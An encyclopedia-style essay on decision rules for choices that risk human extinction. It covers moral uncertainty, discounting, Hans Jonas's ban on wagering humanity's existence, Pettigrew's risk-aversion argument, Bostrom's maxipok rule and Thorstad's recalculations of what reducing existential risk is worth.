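# Decision rules for protecting humanity's long-run future under moral uncertainty and discounting

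## What a decision rule needs: existential risk, moral uncertainty and discounting

A decision rule is a procedure that uses probabilities and values to rank options or choose one. Philosophers, economists and government analysts have proposed several such rules for choices that can affect how well people live centuries from now, and whether there are any people at all. Nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence raise such choices. The subject draws on population ethics, which deals with actions that change who will come into existence, and on decision theory and the economics of public investment.

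Norms about the future are easier to agree on than decision rules. In November 1997 UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, adopted the *Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations*. Article 3 says that present generations should strive to ensure the "maintenance and perpetuation" of humankind. Few people would object to that, but a regulator can't use it to rank permitting a new technology, banning it or waiting, because all three options leave some chance that humanity's future goes wrong.

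Making the norm stricter does not help much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, a flat prohibition on imposing risk is unworkable for governments, because any criminal justice system risks imprisoning innocent people, and permitting a technology with even a tiny accident rate exposes many people to danger they never agreed to. Ignoring risks below some threshold also fails, because small risks add up. A society that refuses every gamble with a 1 per cent chance of extinction, but takes a hundred independent gambles at 0.9 per cent each, has about a 60 per cent chance of going extinct. Reading the norm as "choose whatever carries the least risk" does produce a ranking, but it gives every other good no weight except as a tie-breaker.

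Turning the norm into a usable ranking requires five things: the options, including waiting; the probability of each outcome under each option; an account of whose well-being counts; a weight for well-being that comes later; and a way of combining moral theories that rank the options differently. The first two are mostly matters of fact, even when the facts are hard to establish. The other three are ethical questions, and two people with identical forecasts can reach opposite conclusions if they answer them differently.

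### Whose well-being counts

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. Existential risk is the chance of such a catastrophe. This wording is close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition, quoted in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen, 2023). Bostrom wrote "Earth-originating intelligent life" where most people would write "humans", and the difference can matter. Mogensen imagines a future with no human organisms but with billions of emulated minds running on computers, all descended from scans of human beings. Someone who cares about the species *Homo sapiens* will call that extinction, but someone who cares about minds like ours may not. For catastrophes in the near future, the two readings mostly coincide.

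How bad extinction would be depends on who counts. On the Total View, an outcome is as good as the sum of the well-being of everyone who ever lives in it, so the loss includes all the good lives that would otherwise have followed. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, contrast this with the Average View, on which the value of an outcome is the average lifetime well-being of the people in it and the number of later generations matters much less. On a person-affecting view, only people who already exist, or will exist whatever we choose, count. Extinction is still terrible on this view if it kills everyone now alive, but the loss doesn't include the lives of people who would have come later.

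Person-affecting views and the Total View can recommend the same thing. The Uehiro Centre's *How important is population ethics* (2014) describes a choice between saving 100 million people from malaria, with virtual certainty, and averting a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear war that would kill everyone. With roughly 7 billion people alive in 2014, averting that risk saves 700 million of them in expectation, seven times as many as the malaria programme, even without counting future people. If the risk of war were only 1 per cent, the figure would fall to 70 million. A person-affecting view would then favour the malaria programme, while the Total View would still favour preventing the war, provided that future lives would be good and numerous enough.

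Neutrality about extra people is hard to state exactly. Mogensen sets out a problem, due to the philosopher John Broome, for the view that adding a person with a good life leaves an outcome exactly as good as it was. Suppose one world contains a single person at well-being level 5, and two larger worlds contain that same person plus a second, who is at level 5 in one and level 6 in the other. On this view, each larger world is exactly as good as the small one, so the larger worlds must be exactly as good as each other. Yet one of them is better for the second person and worse for nobody. A common response is to hold that the extra life makes the outcome neither better nor worse nor exactly as good. This avoids the contradiction but leaves some outcomes unranked against each other, so a rule that must return a choice needs a further instruction for those cases.

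### Uncertainty about facts and about morality

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory is true. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, distinguish it from empirical uncertainty, such as not knowing whether it will rain when packing for a walk. Their example of moral uncertainty is a person deciding whether to eat meat, who may know everything relevant about farms and animals and still not know whether eating it is permissible. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give an example closer to public policy. A government knows exactly how a carbon tax would affect people: it would make those now alive worse off and on balance benefit those in the future. The government's members still do not know how to weigh the two groups against each other, and more climate science would not resolve this uncertainty.

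The standard method for decisions under empirical uncertainty is to maximise expected utility. The decision-maker multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a case from Frank Jackson. A doctor can prescribe drug A, which will partly cure a patient's skin complaint, or drug B or C, one of which will cure it completely while the other will kill him. She cannot tell which is which. If a full cure is worth 100, a partial cure 90 and death −100, drug A scores 90, while B and C each score 0 because each is equally likely to cure or kill him. She should prescribe A, even though she knows that one of the other drugs would do better. Mogensen treats humanity's survival as the same kind of gamble. It could go well or very badly, so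 valuing it requires a probability and a value for each possible future.

Philosophers dispute whether moral uncertainty deserves the same treatment. Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden hold that what a person ought to do depends on the moral truth, whatever she believes about it. Harman worries that ignorance of basic morality would otherwise be an excuse, which she thinks it is not. MacAskill and colleagues reply with cases in which the kind of uncertainty seems to make no difference. The thousandth digit of π could not have been different, yet a person who has not worked it out should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the digit is 7. Similarly, someone may be sure that she must not eat persons but unsure whether chickens are persons. She may not know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what makes anything a person, and it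 would be odd if she had to find out before deciding whether to eat chicken. The reply is persuasive at least for public decisions, since an official who does not know which moral theory is true cannot act on an instruction to follow it.

### Expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill and colleagues use "choiceworthiness" for the strength of the reasons in favour of an option, and "credence" for degree of belief, from 0 to 1. Expected choiceworthiness is the value each moral theory gives an option, weighted by credence in that theory and summed:

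EC(A) = p₁ × CW₁(A) + p₂ × CW₂(A) + … + pₙ × CWₙ(A)

Here p₁ is the credence in theory 1, CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A on theory 1, and so on for all n theories. If the facts are also uncertain, each CW is an average over possible outcomes. Greaves and Ord call much the same sum expected moral value.

An invented example shows how the formula works. A government can leave things as they are or approve a risky technology. The technology would give each of the 8 billion people now alive an expected 4 extra years of good life, 32 billion years in all, but would raise the chance of imminent human extinction by 1 percentage point. Each living person would lose 50 good years if humanity went extinct, so the added risk reduces the expected gain by 4 billion years, to 28 billion. Suppose also that, if humanity survives, another 100 billion people will each live 80 good years. The added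 risk then means a further expected loss of 80 billion years, which counts on the Total View but not on the person-affecting view. The table gives the results in billions of good life-years, with the safe option at zero.

| | Total View (credence 0.25) | Person-affecting view (credence 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 0 | 0 |
| Risky option | −52 | +28 |

The risky option scores 0.25 × (−52) + 0.75 × 28 = +8, so the government should approve the technology. With these stakes, it should reject the technology if credence in the Total View exceeds 0.35. The result also depends on how well later lives go, and Mogensen discusses writers, including David Benatar, who think that human lives contain too much suffering to be worth starting. If the average later life were neutral, the −52 would become +28 and both theories would favor approval.

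The calculation also assumes, less visibly, that a unit in one column is worth the same as a unit in the other. Doubling the Total View's numbers leaves the safe option at 0 and moves the risky option to −104. The Total View still ranks the options in the same order, with the same ratios between differences in value. But the expected choiceworthiness of the risky option is now 0.25 × (−104) + 0.75 × 28 = −5, so the government should refuse. More generally, MacAskill and colleagues point out that if a theory fixes only the ratios of differences between options, then any function of the form k × CW + c, with k above zero, represents it equally well. The constant c does not affect the decision, because it shifts every option by the same amount, but the multiplier k can.

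In this example there is at least a natural way to fix k. Both theories count good years of life and differ only over whose years count, so one can treat a year in the life of a person now alive as equally valuable on both. Greaves and Ord suggest such a match between the Total View and a person-affecting view. A match is harder to find for the Total and Average Views. Greaves and Ord compare a population of 4 people at an average welfare level of 50, for a total of 200, with a population of 16 at an average of 25, for a total of 400. With credence split evenly between the two views, the larger population comes out ahead by ½ × (25 − 50) + ½ × (400 − 200) = 87.5. But if the averages are written as 50 million and 25 million, the smaller population wins easily, although the Average View itself has not changed.

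The main difficulty for the formula is making such intertheoretic comparisons, which state how large a difference in value on one theory is relative to a difference on another. Some philosophers, including Hedden, think this difficulty is fatal, while others have proposed normalisation methods to make the scales of different theories comparable. But some moral theories have no scale. A Kantian can hold that murder and lying are both wrong without being able to say how many lies are as bad as one murder. An absolute prohibition on gambling with humanity's existence would be just as hard to enter in the table.

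### Discounting money and discounting people

Even someone certain of the Total View has to decide how much a good year of life in 2226 counts compared with one today, and discounting can mean two different things. A government may discount future consumption, the goods and services people use, because it expects later people to be richer, and an extra £100 does less for a rich person than for a poor one. This lowers the weight of the money but not of the person's well-being. Pure time preference, written δ, is the yearly rate at which well-being counts for less only because it comes later. At a δ of 1 per cent, well-being 200 years ahead gets about 14 per cent of the weight it would have today. If all the later life-years in the example lay 200 years ahead, their expected loss would shrink from 80 billion to about 11 billion, and the risky option would move from −52 to about +17 even on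 the Total View. The social discount rate is the yearly rate at which a government reduces the weight of future costs and benefits for all reasons together. Economists often build it from δ and expected growth using the Ramsey rule, and *Discounting for Public Policy* (Greaves 2017) surveys the debate over it with an emphasis on its ethical foundations. A positive δ is a reason to care less whether extinction prevents later people from existing, while expecting them to be rich is only a reason to send them less money.

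## Hans Jonas's imperative: never stake humanity's existence

Hans Jonas (1903–1993), a German-born philosopher, thought that technology had outgrown traditional ethics. Earlier moral theories dealt mainly with people who lived at the same time and could roughly foresee how their actions would affect one another. Those people did not have to consider whether an action might end the human species. Jonas proposed a principle for such actions in *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (1979), published in English as *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1984).

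The principle has several forms, all of which already appear in Jonas's *Technology and Responsibility* (1980), an essay that grew out of his September 1972 lecture. In the positive form, people should act so that the effects of their actions are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". The simplest negative form is "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth". Jonas addressed it to public policy because a private person's choices rarely have effects on that scale. The word "genuine" means that keeping members of the species alive would not be enough if they could no longer live as human beings, so the imperative covers some ways of remaking people as well as extinction.

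### A duty that there be a humanity

Jonas thought that no familiar moral theory could supply this duty. Immanuel Kant's test was whether a person could will, without contradiction, that everyone act on the same maxim, but a person can will without contradiction that humanity should end, or that present people should trade later people's existence for their own happiness. As an article in Philosophy World Democracy explains, Jonas thought that rights could not ground the duty either, because they depend on reciprocity, and nobody can have reciprocal dealings with people who do not yet exist. He did not appeal to happiness, and wrote that humanity ought to go on even if unhappiness persistently outweighed it. Nor did he appeal to what later people will want. According to the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, he thought that if our descendants had lost their human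 dignity and did not mind, their silence would itself be the gravest accusation.

Jonas's own argument starts from biology, and the Center for Humans and Nature's *Life and the Ethics of Responsibility* sets out the steps. Living things work to keep themselves alive, so purpose is a real feature of nature and not something human minds project onto it. He held that a world containing purposes is better than one without any, which gives living things a value of their own. Human beings can also take responsibility for other living things. The model is a parent with a newborn, whose need creates an obligation without any contract or prospect of anything in return. If humanity disappeared, the capacity for responsibility would disappear with it, so the first responsibility is to ensure that people who can bear it continue to exist.

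The weakest step in Jonas's argument is from the existence of purposes to their goodness. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, points out that Jonas called this step an axiom and conceded in an endnote that it exploits a spontaneous preference for one of two logically possible positions. Most people probably share that preference, but Jonas gives those who don't no reason to change their minds. The comparison with parents doesn't provide one, because a parent's duty to an existing child does not show that anyone has a duty to have children.

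### The heuristics of fear and the ban on wagers

Jonas thought that fear could serve as a heuristic, an aid to discovering what people value. People often know what they do not want before they can say what they do want, and imagining a degraded human future shows them what they would hate to lose. The prospect of nuclear war frightens people readily, but fearing for people several centuries ahead takes effort, because nobody now alive will share their fate. Jonas therefore described two duties, first to picture the remote effects of new technology and then to let that picture affect us.

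Jonas added a rule about evidence, that the prophecy of doom should be given priority over the prophecy of bliss. The effects of modern technology reach much further than anyone can predict, and the possible losses are enormous. Dinneen notes that scholars generally credit Jonas with laying the foundation for the precautionary principle, though he never used the term. Under that principle, regulators should guard against serious threats before the science is certain.

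Fear helps in listing possible outcomes, but less in choosing between options that are all frightening. Abandoning nuclear power, for example, might prevent one disaster but make a climate disaster more likely. The record of past warnings is also hard to use as a check. Jonas observed that people prophesy doom in order to avert it, so it would be unjust to mock them when nothing happens. But a regulator then cannot tell whether the warning worked or was mistaken.

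Jonas's ban on wagers is the closest he came to a decision rule. He wrote that the existence or essence of humanity as a whole must never be "made a stake in the hazards of action". He did allow some drastic gambles with other people's interests, in a German passage included in the University of Vienna's *Hans Jonas*. He argued that only the need to avert the greatest evil, not the hope of the greatest good, can justify staking everything that others have, and then only for their own sake. He concluded that this exception does not cover the great ventures of technology, because people undertake them to improve on what they have achieved, not to rescue it.

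The passage concerns the interests of others and does not expressly mention humanity's existence, and the wording of the ban contains no exception. Jonas can therefore be read in two ways. On the strict reading, nobody may ever gamble with humanity's survival. On the looser reading, people may do so when the alternative is itself the worst evil, much as a surgeon may risk a patient's life to save it.

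On either reading, the ban settles some questions without a discount rate or a count of future people. For example, Jonas would refuse the technology that would give everyone now alive 4 extra years but raise extinction risk by 1 percentage point, because it stakes humanity's existence for the sake of an improvement. He would refuse it however much credence the Total View deserves, and whether extinction threatened in 10 years or in 300.

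### Three attempts at a usable rule

Cases in which every option is dangerous are harder. Suppose engineered pandemics carry a 2 per cent chance of ending humanity this century if governments do nothing new. A research programme on defences would reduce the total risk to 1 per cent, including the risk of an accident in its laboratories. A third option is to run the same programme and also let companies sell the technology freely, which would make everyone much richer but bring the total risk to 1.1 per cent.

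If the ban is an absolute constraint on extinction risk, it forbids all three of the governments' options. One could avoid this by applying the ban only to risks that people actively create. That would permit doing nothing, but doing nothing is the most dangerous of the three options and fits badly with a principle meant to secure the permanence of human life. Another way to avoid the problem is to follow Nick Bostrom's maxipok rule and choose the option most likely to avoid existential catastrophe.

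The looser reading does better here. Governments may run the research programme, because it averts the worst evil, but they may not add free sale, because the extra 0.1 percentage points of risk would bring only wealth. This answer is definite and quite plausible, but it depends on separating rescue from improvement, and a technology that stops engineered pandemics would probably cure ordinary diseases too. The exception also doesn't specify how much governments should give up for a small gain in safety. If a further programme would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.999 per cent at the cost of half the world's health budget, Jonas's principle provides no way to decide whether that is too much.

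Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. It ignores probabilities, although it seems a natural way to formalise the priority of bad forecasts over good ones. The worst outcome of all three options is extinction, so maximin does not distinguish a 2 per cent risk from a 1 per cent risk. It therefore gives governments no guidance in the cases where they most need it. If a fourth option carried no risk of extinction or anything as bad, maximin would become extremely demanding, requiring that option even if it left billions of people poor and sick.

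A probability threshold avoids both problems by permitting any option whose extinction risk is below a set level. A threshold of 1.5 per cent rules out doing nothing and permits either form of the programme. With a threshold of 0.5 per cent, governments again have no permissible option. The result therefore depends mostly on the threshold, and Jonas's argument does not supply a number. He looked to responsible statesmen for restraint and even considered whether a benign tyranny might impose sacrifices that voters would refuse. Dinneen reads those remarks as a further use of fear, meant to provoke people into changing course while they still have a choice.

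Because small risks add up, limits on the risk of a single decision are also easy to evade. Under a 1 per cent limit, a project with a risk of about 3.2 per cent would fail, but its backers could divide it into four stages of 0.8 per cent each, and every stage would pass. A limit on the total risk taken in each century would prevent this, but a constant limit would still be too loose for Jonas because the risks would keep adding up over the centuries. Protecting an indefinite future requires a limit that shrinks over time. If it started at 1 per cent and halved every century, the total risk would stay below 2 per cent forever, but later generations would have to be far more careful than the one that set the rule.

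### Can caution favour extinction?

All of these rules treat extinction as the outcome a cautious person should most want to avoid, which is right only if no other possible outcome is worse. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that a moderately cautious utilitarian should prefer to bring extinction closer. His target is longtermism, the view that securing a long and good future is among the most urgent priorities. He does not ask anyone to act on the conclusion, and says he does not know what to make of it.

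The argument uses risk-weighted expected utility, a theory developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, which lets a person give the worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. For a gamble with two outcomes the formula is:

REU = worse outcome + R(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

Here p is the probability of the better outcome, and the function R describes the person's attitude to risk. R rises throughout, from R(0) = 0 to R(1) = 1. If R(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If R(p) = p^1.5, the person is cautious, and a 50 per cent chance of the better outcome gets a weight of only about 35 per cent.

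Pettigrew gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. At one reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second reserve has the higher expected utility, 50 against 49, yet choosing the first seems reasonable. With an exponent of 1.5 applied to the probability, the gamble is worth about 35 species to her, so she chooses the first reserve.

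The same formula can also rank extinction above survival. Suppose that a flourishing future is worth +100, extinction 0 and a future of general misery −100, and that survival has a 60 per cent chance of leading to flourishing and a 40 per cent chance of leading to misery. The expected utility of survival is +20. With an exponent of 1.5, its risk-weighted value is −100 + 0.465 × 200, or about −7, which is worse than extinction. Someone with this attitude to risk would favour survival only if the chance of flourishing were above 63 per cent.

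Pettigrew assumes the happy future is far more likely than the miserable one and reaches the same result. In his model, a unit of value is a year of life lived with extraordinary pleasure, so 10 billion people living this way for a billion years gives 10¹⁹ units. The table shows his values and probabilities, along with the weights that follow from an exponent of 1.5. Probabilities and weights are out of 10 million.

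| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-averse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 100 | 0.3 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 9.9 million | about 9.85 million |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 100,000 | about 150,000 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 | 1.5 |

The long happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one but gets only about a fifth as much weight. A donor can support a Happy Future Fund, which lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, or a Quiet End Foundation, which raises it by the same amount through peaceful means. Either way, the probabilities of the other three futures change in proportion. By ordinary expected utility, the Happy Future Fund gains about a billion units. By risk-weighted expected utility, the Quiet End Foundation ranks first and the Happy Future Fund last, because making survival more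 likely also makes the miserable future more likely.

Pettigrew finds that the result holds if the initial probability of extinction is much higher, or if the donation has a larger or smaller effect on it. But if both charities also spend money on making good futures more likely than bad ones, the Happy Future Fund soon overtakes its rival at an exponent of 1.5, although more risk-averse donors would still reject it. With the figures in the table, lowering the exponent from 1.5 to 1.4 is also enough to put the Happy Future Fund ahead again. In Sheila's terms, that is the difference between valuing the gamble at 35 birds and at 38, which seems too small to decide the case for human survival.

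Jonas would reject the ranking of outcomes that Pettigrew's argument starts from. If humanity ought to go on even when unhappiness outweighs happiness, then a long miserable future is not worse than extinction, and more caution gives more reason to prevent extinction. Jonas might still object to Pettigrew's miserable future, in which an oligarchy may have enslaved nearly everyone, on the ground that such lives are not genuinely human. Pettigrew grants that his result could be reversed if humanity's existence had enough value of its own, but he doubts that it has such value. He thinks human beings matter because of what they can do, such as making art and caring for one another, and in the miserable future they never do these things. Jonas and Pettigrew disagree about value, so no attitude to risk can resolve their disagreement.

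### Whose attitude to risk should count?

So far the argument applies only to people who are risk-averse. Pettigrew extends it to everyone with a case about eight climbers roped together on a mountain. Their leader has to choose between a dangerous ascent and a safe descent, with no time to consult the others. All eight agree about the probabilities and about how good or bad each outcome would be, but three are cautious enough to want to go down and five want to go on. Pettigrew thinks the leader should take them down, because a decision that could seriously harm others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people are risk-averse and future people probably will be too, so a donor who chooses on their behalf should be cautious whatever her own attitude to risk.

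Buchak defends the stronger principle that when we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should choose for them as if they had the most cautious reasonable attitude. Pettigrew finds this too strict. He says a government may build nuclear power stations if the great majority think the benefits are worth the danger, even though it can be reasonable to fear nuclear power enough to reject it. His version gives cautious people's attitudes extra weight but not a veto, and he leaves open how much weight they should get.

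Andreas Mogensen objects that respect for other people's attitudes to risk does not support this kind of caution about future generations. His objection depends on whether one accounts for risk before or after combining people's well-being. One can work out how good the gamble is for each person, given her own attitude to risk, and then combine the results. Alternatively, one can add up everyone's well-being within each outcome and then apply a single attitude to risk to the totals.

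Pettigrew's example of Ann and Bob shows how much the two methods can differ. Ann is neutral about risk and Bob is slightly averse to it. Under option A, Ann gains 12 units or loses 8 on a coin toss, while Bob gets 0. Under option B, Bob faces the coin toss and Ann gets 1 for certain. Both prefer A, since Ann likes the gamble and Bob would rather avoid it. But the totals are 12 or −8 under A and 13 or −7 under B, so B has the higher total however the coin lands. Pettigrew replies that B is the right choice under any plausible theory that ranks outcomes by total well-being, including the expected utility theory that longtermists use. He is right, but it is hard to see how a method respects people's attitudes to risk if it can go against everyone's preferences about a gamble.

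Mogensen argues that respect requires the person-by-person method, which is incompatible with consequentialism, the view that only the goodness of outcomes matters. The method also may fail when a choice affects who will exist. Someone who would be born only in the long happy future has no level of well-being in the other futures, so it is unclear what gamble she faces. Adding up totals first avoids this problem, but Mogensen thinks respect for people's attitudes cannot justify doing so. He knows of no principle that gives acceptable results when populations vary and shows proper respect when they are fixed.

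Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, dispute that we need to consider other people's attitudes to risk at all. They also appeal to the non-identity problem, which arises because large choices about the future change who is born. A climber whose leader ignores her caution can complain that she would have been safer otherwise, but a person who owes her existence to a risky policy usually can't, because under the safer policy someone else would have lived instead. These objections make it much harder to require caution of everyone on behalf of future people. They don't apply to a donor who is cautious on her own account and thinks that a miserable future would be worse than none.

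## Bostrom's rule: maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe

Nick Bostrom proposed the maxipok rule for people who want to do good impartially, giving no special weight to themselves, their country or their own century. Under the rule, they should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome" (hence the name), meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Bostrom discussed the rule in 2013, but the main argument for it comes from a paper he published in 2003.

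Maxipok can rank options that are all dangerous, which Jonas's ban on wagers cannot. Of the three policies on engineered pandemics, it selects the research programme without free sale. It would also require governments to spend half the world's health budget to cut the risk by a further thousandth of a percentage point, unless the damage to health care would raise existential risk. Most people would object to that, and whether they are right depends on how much value such a small reduction protects.

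### Why safety beats speed

Bostrom (2003) begins *Astronomical Waste* with an apparent argument for settling space quickly. Stars are already burning energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support people with good lives. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every century of delay would forgo 10²³ potential lives, or more than 10 trillion a second. Bostrom estimates the loss at about 10²⁹ lives a second if the stars instead powered computers running minds. On the Total View, settling space even one second sooner would seem to do more good than almost any charity.

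Bostrom nevertheless concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now would change the date of settlement by years or decades. If the resources lasted a billion years and yielded the same value each year, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1 per cent of the total. Raising the chance of ever settling space by one percentage point gains at least as much, so Bostrom says it would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. Raising the chance from 80 to 81 per cent, for example, would be worth a delay of about 12 million years. For a utilitarian, he writes, the instruction to maximise expected utility simplifies to "Minimize existential risk!"

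This exchange rate is very sensitive to discounting. Bostrom assumes that a good life counts equally whenever it occurs. He adds that some discounting would not change his conclusion, but the rate would have to be very low. With pure time preference of 0.1 per cent a year, a 10-year delay loses about 1 per cent of the value of a constant stream of good lives, so reducing risk by one percentage point would justify about 10 years of delay instead of 10 million. At 1 per cent a year, it would justify about one year.

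The conclusion also depends on the Total View. On a person-affecting view, Bostrom notes, sudden extinction would take perhaps 40 years of life from each of the 6 billion or so people then alive, a disaster roughly on the scale of world poverty or disease. If advanced technology might keep some of them alive long enough to enjoy space settlement, they also have a reason to want that technology soon. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to balance the risk of people dying of old age against that of a catastrophe that kills everyone.

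### From expected value to maxipok

A total utilitarian who is neutral about risk ranks options by their expected total well-being. Let P be the chance that an option avoids existential catastrophe, H the value of the future if it does and L the value if it does not. Then:

expected value = P × H + (1 − P) × L = L + P × (H − L)

If H and L are the same for every option, and H is greater than L, the option with the highest P has the highest expected value. A risk-averse person would choose the same option, since with only two possible outcomes everyone should prefer a higher chance of the better one. Risk neutrality matters once people have to decide whether to accept a sure loss for a small increase in P.

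L can differ between options because existential catastrophe includes permanently miserable futures like Pettigrew's, which may be worse than extinction. In an example where a flourishing future has a value of 100, extinction 0 and misery −100, a policy might cut the chance of extinction from 5 to 3.5 per cent but create a 1 per cent chance of misery. Maxipok recommends this policy because it reduces total existential risk from 5 to 4.5 per cent, even though expected value falls from 95 to 94.5.

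Bostrom's best-known estimate of the stakes leaves out space settlement and digital minds. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, sets out the arithmetic. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, they will have 10¹⁸ years of life between them, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. One millionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁸, so a reduction in risk of that size is worth:

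10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

By this calculation, a change in probability too small for anyone to measure is worth 100 million lives. Thorstad cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save one person from malaria. At that price, saving 100 million lives would cost $500 billion. A donor who accepts Bostrom's arithmetic should therefore prefer the tiny reduction in risk to $500 billion worth of bed nets.

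The multiplication treats one escape from catastrophe as securing the whole billion years. But a billion years is 10 million centuries, and humanity has to survive all of them. With a constant risk of r per century, its chance of doing so is (1 − r)^10,000,000. For that chance to reach even 10⁻⁸, r has to be below about 2 in a million. The longtermist estimates that Thorstad cites for this century are mostly around 15 to 20 per cent. If later centuries are as dangerous as this one, people would have to make every century about a hundred thousand times safer to achieve Bostrom's tiny reduction in total risk.

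### What one century of safety is worth

People alive today can probably do something about the risk in their own century, but much less about the risk a million years from now. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad works out what a reduction in this century's risk is worth by itself. His simplest model, which he takes from the philosopher Toby Ord, gives every century of human existence the same value v and the same risk r, and treats every existential catastrophe as extinction. A century counts only if humanity gets through it, so the expected value of the future is:

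V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + …

Multiplying both sides by (1 − r) gives the same series without its first term:

(1 − r)V = v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + …

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves rV = v(1 − r), and therefore:

V = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the future is worth only 4 times as much as one century, compared with 999 times at 0.1 per cent. In this model, the risk r works like a discount rate, even though well-being counts equally whenever it occurs.

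Now suppose people can remove a fraction f of this century's risk, reducing it from r to (1 − f)r. Their chance of getting through the century rises by fr. If they do get through, they gain the value of this century and of everything that follows, which is v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r. The benefit is therefore:

fr × v/r = fv

The risk r cancels out. Halving a 20 per cent risk adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 5v, and halving a 2 per cent risk adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a future worth 50v, so each reduction is worth half of v. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth no more than one extra century of human life.

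In Thorstad's model, a high existential risk is no reason to spend more on reducing it, though people who think the risk is high usually see it as one. If the reduction is a fixed number of percentage points, a higher risk makes it less valuable. Lowering this century's risk r by an absolute amount a is worth av/r, which falls as r rises. In Bostrom's scenario v is a billion lives, so at a risk of 20 per cent his reduction of 10⁻⁸ is worth 10⁻⁸ × 10⁹ / 0.2 = 50 lives, rather than the 100 million in his original calculation.

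Thorstad applies similar corrections to a well-known estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered a $250 billion biosecurity programme that would remove 1 per cent of the risk of a biological catastrophe, and assumed that 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. At the top of their range, with a biological risk of 2 per cent per century, the programme costs 12.5 cents per year of life saved. When Thorstad includes other dangers, for a total risk of 20 per cent per century, the cost rises to $50. If the programme also affects only this century's risk, the cost rises to $250. His benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100, so the programme goes from 800 times as cost-effective as those charities to less than half as cost-effective.

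Later centuries could be more populous or happier than this one. *High risk, low reward* therefore includes versions in which the Nth century from now is worth N, N² or N³ times as much as the present one. The table gives the value of reducing this century's risk by a tenth, in multiples of v.

| Risk per century | No growth | Linear growth | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
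| 20% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 60.5 |
| 2% | 0.1 | 5 | 495 | 73,505 |
| 0.2% | 0.1 | 50 | 49,950 | about 75 million |

Growth makes safety more valuable at every level of risk, but unless the growth is exponential, the largest values appear only where risk is low. Even at a 20 per cent risk per century, a future whose value grew by a quarter every century would have infinite expected value. Thorstad doubts that anything can grow exponentially forever, and points out that at 2.1 per cent a year, income per person would pass $10¹⁰⁰ within 110 centuries.

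Making every century somewhat safer also adds little value. Permanently cutting a 20 per cent risk per century by 10 per cent is worth about 0.56v, while cutting it by 90 per cent, which would be an extraordinary achievement, is worth 45v.

### If the danger is temporary

Many people who think humanity is in great danger also think the danger will pass. The astronomer Carl Sagan called this period the time of perils. A civilisation acquires the power to destroy itself before it learns to control that power, and those that survive become much safer. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries, including this one, and then falls permanently to a much lower level s. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth:

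fv × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × v(1 − s)/s

The first part is the benefit during the dangerous period, which is always less than v. In the second part, fr is the extra chance of surviving this century, (1 − r)^(N − 1) is the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries, and v(1 − s)/s is the value of the safe future after them. With r at 20 per cent, N at 2 and s at 0.1 per cent, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 0.02 × 0.8 × 999v, or 16v, compared with 0.1v without the later safety. The next table shows how this value changes with the length of the dangerous period and the risk after it, again in multiples of v.

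| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

*High risk, low reward* compares this to someone having a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only for the weekend and she can expect a long, happy life afterwards, she should try very hard to survive. If it lasts all year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, and it makes more sense to enjoy the time she has.

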